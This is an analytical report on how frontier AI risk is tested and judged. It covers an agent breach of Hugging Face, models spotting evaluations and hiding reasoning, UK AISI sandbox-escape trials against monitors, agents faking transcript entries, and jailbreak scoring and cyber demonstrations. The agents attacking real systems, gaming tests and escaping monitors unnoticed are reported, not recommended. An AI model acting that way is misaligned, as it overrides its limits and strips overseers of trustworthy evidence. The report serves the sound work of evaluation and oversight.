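The incident also exposed a gap in frameworks that focus on public release. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so it might never require any for a research model below that level, however many copies the company ran internally. A model can also be more dangerous during testing than after release, because evaluators turn off its safeguards to measure its full abilities.

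Other organisations besides OpenAI have made this kind of mistake. Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has disclosed a milder incident, in which its staff accidentally set a model an impossible cyber task and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

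### When the model suspects a test

Developers and governments both rely on tests to predict how a model will behave once people are using it. The prediction fails if the model behaves differently when it thinks somebody is testing it.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model does what its developer intends when it has a chance to misbehave. A model might behave well whether or not it considers that it is being evaluated, but evaluators cannot easily tell whether considering this changed its behaviour.

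Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classes as likely tests and in 10% of those it classes as real. If it classes 96% of its test tasks as likely tests, evaluators will see it misbehave about 1.4% of the time. If it classes all users' tasks as real, it will misbehave in 10% of them, about seven times the rate evaluators saw. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had correctly identified their task as a test, and behaved worse because they were trying to pass it.

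Evaluators can sometimes detect such suspicion by reading the model's chain of thought, but models increasingly don't need to write their reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the British findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at keeping a subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

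In another experiment, UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

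*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these figures, reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The figures do not mean that anyone misled the public, but even an honest developer now has less reason to be confident in a good test result than it had a year ago. A government running the same tests has the same problem.

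Even the record of what a model did may be unreliable. METR found that about 7% of the agents in its Hugging Face data had faked some entries in their own transcripts, apparently as small trials. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They noticed no lies from these agents but could not rule them out.

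### The case for trusting developers

Developers have volunteered bad news about their own models. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level and announced this the next day, inviting scrutiny of a product it wanted to sell. It then paused parts of its work and kept Astra's strongest cyber functions from most users, much as Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners. A company that cared only about sales would probably have done less, although holding a model back can be good publicity, and by September OpenAI also had reason to avoid a fight with the Commerce Department.

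Developers also know things that outsiders do not, such as how they trained a model and how earlier versions behaved, and they can question the staff who built it. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI but could not run the research model, which the company had locked away, and needed OpenAI's staff to retrieve and explain the data. OpenAI also removed some details of the model's training from the published report.

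However, it is not enough for someone in the company to have this knowledge. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the messages meant.

Outside testers have sometimes agreed with developers. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. METR did not test this, but thought the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, which supports OpenAI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol was safer in public use than in the test. Federal reviewers had also cleared Sol for its general release on 9 July. They may well have been right about the public version, but their approval covered only that version, and copies of Sol without those classifiers were taking part in the attack that week.

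OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on evaluations by UK AISI and the independent evaluator Apollo Research, which makes it easier for readers to compare outside results with the company's own. But a developer that chooses its testers and can edit their reports still has some control over how much disagreement the public sees. For example, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

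### How strong is the evidence of bad faith?

The strongest evidence concerns xAI. It broke a promise to share evaluation results when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework, and the final version, published in August, dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report both events. It looks as if xAI changed its standard to suit a model it had already released, although it could have had a better reason that it never gave.

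The case against OpenAI is less clear. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July, weeks after the break-in, the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies doing so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Moving the team's work elsewhere would not in itself be dishonest. If California proved its claim that OpenAI misled the public, that would be evidence of bad faith.

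Developers' honest mistakes are better documented than bad faith, and may be harder for a government to deal with. Officials can punish a company for lying and require it to publish its test results, but neither measure would have helped much in July, when OpenAI did not know how capable its own model was. To catch a mistake like that, someone has to examine the model before the developer begins its riskiest tests, without starting from the developer's estimate.

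## What does a capability demonstration prove?

A capability demonstration is a test or incident in which a model does something dangerous and someone offers the result as evidence for a decision. Examples include Amazon's report on Fable 5 and the attacks that GPT-6 Astra built against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Demonstrations persuade people more easily than arguments about safety frameworks do, because anyone can see that the software broke. But an official who wants to restrict a model has to argue that releasing it could lead to serious harm, and a single success supports that argument but isn't enough on its own.

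### From one success to serious harm

The full argument consists of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A common way for it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model did this once | A result that other people can check | The model had seen the answer in training |
| It can do it reliably | The number of attempts, including failures, and their total cost | The developer reports only the best run |
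| A hostile user could get it to | Tests with the safeguards on, by people as skilled as the likely attacker | Experts used an unguarded version |
| That user could not do so otherwise | The same task with other models and ordinary tools | A free model does just as well |
| Serious harm would follow | Facts about real targets, their defences and how quickly their owners can repair them | Nobody uses the system that the model broke |

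An official who is 80% sure of each of the five claims, assuming that the ones before it are true, should be only 33% sure of all five (0.8⁵). A one-in-three chance of serious harm may be ample reason to act, but a dramatic demonstration makes the harm seem much more certain than that.

How much a model's reliability matters depends on the danger. If a model finds a flaw in a popular program, one success is enough, because anyone who learns of the flaw can then exploit it without the model. Someone who needs advice through months of laboratory work needs a more reliable model, since one that is usually wrong may be worse than a textbook.

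### Claude Mythos Preview and the software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In the tests, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and mostly left it to work alone (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026).

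The evidence that the model found previously unknown software flaws is very good. The model cannot have memorised flaws that nobody knew about, and a standard tool can automatically confirm whether flaws of the kind the team concentrated on are real. The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

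Carlini and colleagues also reported enough failures to give an idea of reliability. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a harder test, Mythos Preview had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source software. It took complete control of ten fully patched targets, a success rate of 0.14%, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

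Even a 0.14% success rate can be useful to an attacker who can tell a success from a failure, because they can keep trying after hundreds of failures. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the worst bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

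It is less clear whether a hostile user could have done the same. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning, so a user evidently does not need to be an expert. But these engineers worked for the company that built the model, so their experience is weak evidence of how well safeguards would have stopped an outsider.

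The comparison with what people could already do is stronger. Human reviewers and automated tools had missed some of these flaws for decades, and Anthropic's previous model could rarely exploit the flaws it found.

Anthropic's estimate of the potential harm relied partly on extrapolation. It said it had found thousands of further high- and critical-severity flaws, but outside contractors had manually reviewed only 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the reviewers first, so those 198 may not be typical of the rest. Some of the flaws were also less useful to an attacker than they first appeared. For example, the model could not build a working attack from a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. But software makers had fully patched fewer than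 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so an attacker with the same model would have had many unpatched ones to target.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* explained that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing because malicious users could have used it to find and exploit flaws. Nobody had yet used the model to hurt anyone, but the evidence for the other claims was strong enough to justify staged access.

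### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

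The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and the designers could restore the original security by doubling the key size, but doing so would remove most of the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

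Outsiders could easily check this result by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had provided as a challenge. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also accepted the finding, although some of the university's researchers had helped design HAWK.

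The researcher who ran the experiment had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave the model project-management advice. A hostile user would therefore have needed $100,000 and access to a model that Anthropic had not released, but not rare expertise. The attack also required no new mathematics. Green thought the model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it, so a patient human team might have found the attack too.

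Only the claim of serious harm fails completely. Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so an official could not have cited harm to its users as grounds for restricting Mythos Preview. NIST's contest is also meant to find weaknesses before adoption. The better argument for a restriction would have been that a model able to break HAWK might also break something in use. That was a guess in July, but it looked much more plausible by December.

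### Does AI help beginners in a laboratory?

Biological weapons are harder to study this way, because no responsible researcher will carry out the dangerous task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used harmless substitutes. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

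The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

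The trial recorded only nine successes, too few for a precise estimate. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures and finished one of the tasks about six days sooner. These results suggest that the models helped modestly, but the combined analysis deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

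AI helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners were not getting the most out of the models. Someone who knew what to ask might gain more.

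The laboratory trial should give officials little comfort, mainly because it tested novices and so cannot show whether a model is safe in the hands of a disgruntled microbiologist. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the milder claim that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Help for novices still matters, because there are far more of them than experts.

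The trial is also old for this field. Participants used models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026, yet *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* was still relying on both of these studies in September 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped run the trial, says that careful long-term studies do not fit companies' release schedules and proposes running one every six months. It also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

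### Why failing to show a danger proves less

One confirmed success proves that a model can do something, even if every later attempt fails. A failure shows only that the model did not do it on that attempt, with that method. How much a series of failures proves depends on how many times an attacker will try.

If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

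Suppose evaluators make 1,000 attempts and never succeed. If the true success rate were 0.3%, they would see 1,000 failures about 5% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, they can rule out success rates above about 0.3%, but not lower ones.

Suppose the true success rate is 0.01%. The evaluators would see no successes nine times out of ten, but attackers who together made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would cost less than $200,000 at the price of the OpenBSD search. The evaluators would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to rule out that rate.

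Real attempts are not independent, and the risk is usually greater than a calculation assuming independence suggests. Attackers drop methods that fail and copy ones that work. If an attacker starts with a 0.01% success rate per attempt and doubles it after every 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success within 5,000 attempts is over 95%, compared with 39% without learning. Evaluators' attempts also tend to resemble one another. From a thousand variations on one prompt, evaluators may learn a lot about that prompt and almost nothing about a different approach.

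But developers can adapt too. If a developer monitors requests and closes an attacker's account after 50 suspicious ones, the attacker may never make 10,000 attempts. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model this way.

Anthropic came close to a false negative of its own in July. Alongside their work on HAWK, its researchers asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method. At first the model would not try, because it judged further progress impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. After a few more short, encouraging messages, the model found an attack that Anthropic estimates is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have reported in good faith that the model could not improve on the existing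 attacks.

Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Developers present weak negative results as reassurance. Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection ran a trial comparing how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped beginners plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that the sample was small and contained an outlier, yet it concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because a small trial can easily miss a large effect, and even a perfect tie would show only that the two models help equally. Small studies are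 common. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two earlier laboratory trials with eight and ten participants.

A negative result is much stronger evidence if evaluators switch off the safeguards, try many different methods, use as many resources as a serious attacker would and state in advance how large an effect they could detect. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, which met some of these conditions. That testing makes it likely that a universal jailbreak would be hard to find, but it does not show that none exists, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one.

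### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The common scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with its partners after the June order has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools. The score is low if weaker public models can do the same, and high if the jailbreak would speed up even experts considerably.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
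- **Ease of weaponization:** how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. Skilled prompting and many retries score low, while a technique that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could obtain the technique. It scores low if finding it takes specialist knowledge and high if it is already widely available online.

Anthropic promised more details soon, but the partners do not appear to have published a later version. Neither side has published scores for the June bypass, so the scores below are inferred from what each side said about it.

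| Criterion | On the government's account | On Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High: it opened up abilities that no other public model had | Very low: every model tested could reproduce the one exploit |
| Breadth | High: it removed the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Low: it unlocked one borderline behaviour |
| Ease of weaponization | Probably high, though officials gave no details | High for the prompting, but the result was hardly a weapon |
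| Discoverability | High if a China-linked group already had it, otherwise unclear | Probably fairly high, since the request was an ordinary one |

The two accounts differ mainly on capability gain and breadth. Anthropic says the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which implies that the technique was easy to use and not especially hard to stumble on. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by security specialists who helped draft the open letter against the order, explains that such a request is hard to classify because defenders need a model to find flaws in code and attackers can use the same ability.

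The scale could not have settled the dispute on 12 June, but with it both sides would have known what to test. They could have measured capability gain by giving the same tasks to other models, as Anthropic did, and breadth by trying the bypass on harder and more varied targets.

Anthropic has not explained how to combine the four scores, and the method could change the result. Suppose each runs from 0 to 3. On Anthropic's account, the June bypass might get 0 for capability gain, 0 for breadth and 3 for each of the other two. Those scores add up to 6 out of 12, a middling total for something that offers an attacker nothing new, but multiply to 0. Multiplying seems more accurate here, because a technique that is easy to find and use is harmless if it unlocks nothing dangerous. But if a jailbreak that unlocked only one task scored 0 for breadth, multiplying would also give it 0 overall, even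 if that task were catastrophic.

The wording of the third criterion also needs work. The criterion is meant to measure how hard it is to turn a jailbreak into an attack, but its scores are based on how hard it is to get the jailbreak to work. An attacker might get a model to reveal a flaw with one prompt and then need months to exploit it.

### Who stages a demonstration, and why?

Developers stage most of the best-known demonstrations and benefit from them. When Anthropic showed that Mythos Preview could outdo human specialists, it warned the world and advertised its model at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how, in September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to show investors a fast-growing business while showing governments an acceptable level of risk. A developer therefore has reason to make a capability look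 impressive and the remaining danger look small, which it can do by showing off the model and then praising its safeguards.

Warnings can also create demand for the products of the companies that issue them. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell tools that a worried hospital would buy. The results from Mythos Preview support the warning despite this commercial interest, and they are stronger evidence than the number of signatures.

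Officials have an interest too, because a frightening demonstration strengthens the case for their authority, and they can classify the details that anyone would need to challenge the demonstration. A company that reports a flaw in another company's model may be acting out of concern, or it may want to please the government or hurt a competitor.

Since almost everybody has a motive, it is more useful to ask what would be hard to fake. Code that outsiders can run is the best evidence. Analysis on paper is much weaker until experts have checked it. Mythos Preview worked out its AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Nobody can test the attack by running it, because it would take about 2⁸⁹ operations. Green warns that models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones.

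### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Sometimes a demonstration is too dangerous to publish. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact timing of the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

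Rumours had been spreading for weeks. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague posts by company employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks much of the early talk came from a misreading of remarks by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He concludes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) that the fears had a real basis, but that some people were wrong to claim that encryption had been "cracked". Anthropic had also just published an unrelated theoretical attack on the newer standards, which added to the confusion.

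Government statements were better evidence for outsiders than the rumours. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These positions are compatible because replacing encryption takes years, and a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

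The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not explain how British experts had checked the discovery, so his confirmation may not be fully independent of the American one.

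The organisations' actions are also informative. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The change is expensive, so they are unlikely to be bluffing. The British centre, by contrast, kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems, although Whitehouse insisted that the deadline was not optional. This suggests that the weaknesses are real and serious but that officials do not expect criminals to exploit them soon.

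The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the models found something, and says very little about the rest. Outsiders do not know how much the attacks cost, how much human experts contributed or whether a released model could repeat the work. Cryptographers have several ways to establish more without publishing a method:

1. A developer can let trusted experts examine the work in secret. This is quick, but the public has to trust the experts.
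2. It can publish a hash, a short fingerprint of a document that does not reveal the contents. Anthropic did this for some of Mythos Preview's findings. When it later publishes the document, anyone can confirm that it is the one Anthropic held at the time. A hash does not show that the document is correct.
3. Outsiders can create fresh secret keys and ask the developer to recover them. This is convincing, but only works if the attack is cheap enough to run, perhaps on a weakened version as with HAWK.
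4. It can give a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a claim is true without revealing why.

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support its claim to have an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break a common form of encryption with about a twentieth of the logical qubits (the computer's basic units) that experts had thought necessary. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan soon found that Google's first proof system could also "prove" false claims, including that the algorithm needed none of the logical operations it required. Google corrected the flaw in April, but the algorithm had stayed secret for only a few days.

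Even a flawless proof would show only that an attack works. Officials deciding whether to restrict the model that found it would also need to know how soon someone else would find the same attack. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but Google's experience suggests that a secret method may not stay secret for long once rivals know it exists.

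## Should a model be judged by its total risk or by what it adds?

When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, Anthropic claimed that its safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry", not that the model was harmless. Whether this is a good defence depends on whether officials judge a model by its total risk or by the risk it adds.

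A model's total risk is the chance that it plays a part in a disaster, either because somebody misuses it or because it acts on its own. Its marginal risk is the chance of the disaster if the developer releases the model, minus the chance if the developer does not:

marginal risk = P(disaster | release) − P(disaster | no release)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack next year, but in nine cases out of ten the attacker would have succeeded with a rival's model anyway. The model's total risk is 1%, and its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, is 0.1%. An official whose limit is 0.5% would block the model if the limit applied to total risk and allow it if the limit applied to marginal risk.

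If the model had no rivals, its total and marginal risk would both be 1%, and the two standards would give the same result. Marginal risk can therefore fall by nine-tenths as competitors catch up, even if the model doesn't change. It can even be negative if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do.

Officials should state a limit on marginal risk in deaths or percentage points rather than as a percentage increase. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

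### Who uses marginal risk?

The idea of judging a model by the risk it adds became popular during an argument about open-weight models. Some researchers had warned that these models could explain how to make a pandemic virus. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) replied that much of this information was already on the internet. It asked anyone making such a warning to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show how much risk open models add, consider how defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. Six of the seven studies it examined had not done all of this.

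Kapoor and colleagues then applied their method and found a low marginal risk from open models that search for software flaws, but a considerable one from models that make fake sexual images of real people. For the first finding, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That was reasonable in February 2024, but Claude Mythos Preview made it doubtful two years later. They also warned that their method was not a complete basis for release decisions, partly because it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

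Governments soon adopted the approach. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, used it in a report that President Biden had ordered on open-weight models. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that openness should be judged by marginal risk.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that in October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks also compared their models with their competitors': Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. The 2024 version dropped both conditions.

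The EU's code of practice seems to let developers compare their models with open-weight models when deciding how well to protect their own against theft. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for other safeguards.

Both sides in the June dispute also used marginal reasoning when they argued about what other models could do.

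### Why restrict one model if its equals are on sale?

A restriction prevents only the harm that people could not have caused some other way. If an attacker can switch from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 in a minute and get the same result, withdrawing Fable 5 deprives its users of a great deal without protecting anyone. Anthropic's retest on other models suggests that this was true of the specific flaws Amazon reported.

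It was not necessarily true of the model as a whole. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and that Fable 5 offered "no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. Since the two are the same underlying model, Fable 5's marginal risk depends on how likely those safeguards are to fail. If Mythos 5 without safeguards would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, Fable 5 would add about 0.05 points given a 5% chance of a universal jailbreak, and half a point given a 50% chance. The retest shows what one bypass produced, but does not measure how likely a universal jailbreak is.

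Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for arguing that a model adds little misuse risk because an equally capable one is already available. Attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. They doubt that the last condition usually holds, because two models with different strengths may help an attacker more than either would alone.

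The argument is much weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, so a second one with the same fault harms more people if it attracts new users. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. OpenAI could not have excused the attack on Hugging Face by saying that other companies' agents could have done the same.

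### How small increases add up

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, and each new release raises it by a tenth of its current level.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 5th | 1.61% | 0.15 points | 0.61 points |
| 10th | 2.59% | 0.24 points | 1.59 points |
| 20th | 6.73% | 0.61 points | 5.73 points |

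After ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was, although each developer could truthfully say that its model increased the risk by only 10%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. A limit of 0.2 percentage points per release would block the ninth release, which would add 0.21. But developers could still make ten releases that added 0.19 points each, for a total of 1.9.

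Nobody has measured how much risk a typical release adds, and 10% is only an illustration. The risk could also fall between releases as defences improve, but nobody would know without tracking the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let risk across the industry rise undetected.

A worse problem arises when two developers each count the other's model as part of the baseline. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% with neither model on sale, and 3% with one or both. Each developer can correctly say that withdrawing its model would not reduce the risk, because the other model would still be available. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, even though together they triple the total risk.

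Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can say the worker would have died anyway. Some legal systems still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they all helped to cause.

Developers can also start this process before a rival has released anything. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that if they are allowed to count the models they expect from competitors, each might act recklessly because it expects the others to. They can misjudge a rival's model, since they rarely know all of its safeguards. Developers can be unsure even about their own models, as Anthropic was in 2025 about whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold.

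### A fixed baseline, a cap or a common rule

One solution is to compare every model with the same point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers don't use the same baseline consistently. OpenAI's framework contains both. It tracks only harms that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, but it also lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker.

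With a fixed baseline, the developer of the twentieth model in the table would have to report a rise of 5.73 points, and each of the two rivals a rise of 2. These figures show how much danger AI has added, but not whether blocking one more model would reduce that danger. The baseline also becomes less useful as it ages, because defences too have changed since 2023.

A regulator could instead cap the combined risk from all models. This would limit the risk the public cares about, but catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate the total precisely. The cap could also be unfair. If it were 2% and existing models had already brought the risk to 1.95%, a careful new developer whose model added 0.1 percentage points would have to stay off the market while the most dangerous model remained on sale. A sensible regulator would first make the developer of the most dangerous model improve or withdraw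 it.

The most practical solution is a common rule for all models with equivalent capabilities. The regulator would assess how much risk the whole group adds, which is 2 points in the example of the two rivals, and could then restrict both or require the same safeguards from both. A common rule would also show when a standard is unreasonable. If officials had withdrawn every model that could produce the exploit in Amazon's report, they would have had to withdraw at least eight others, and hardly anyone would have thought the exploit serious enough to justify that.

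A common rule is hard to apply to everyone who offers an equivalent model. The Commerce Department cannot recall a Chinese company's model from computers in China, and the White House's voluntary reviews leave out open-weight models even in the United States. MacCarthy (2026) objects to this exclusion in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, noting that American startups and large companies widely use capable Chinese open models.

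Until one rule covers all equivalent models, officials need to know both the models' combined risk and the risk each one adds when the others are available. They can use the combined risk to decide whether a rule is worth having, and the added risk to decide whether an order against a single model would do any good.

### Open-weight models raise the baseline permanently

If a closed model turns out to be too dangerous, its developer can withdraw it and the risk should fall again. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can also remove its safeguards. Once a dangerous open-weight model is released, developers can compare every later model with an alternative that is permanently available.

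This happened with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 14 August the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

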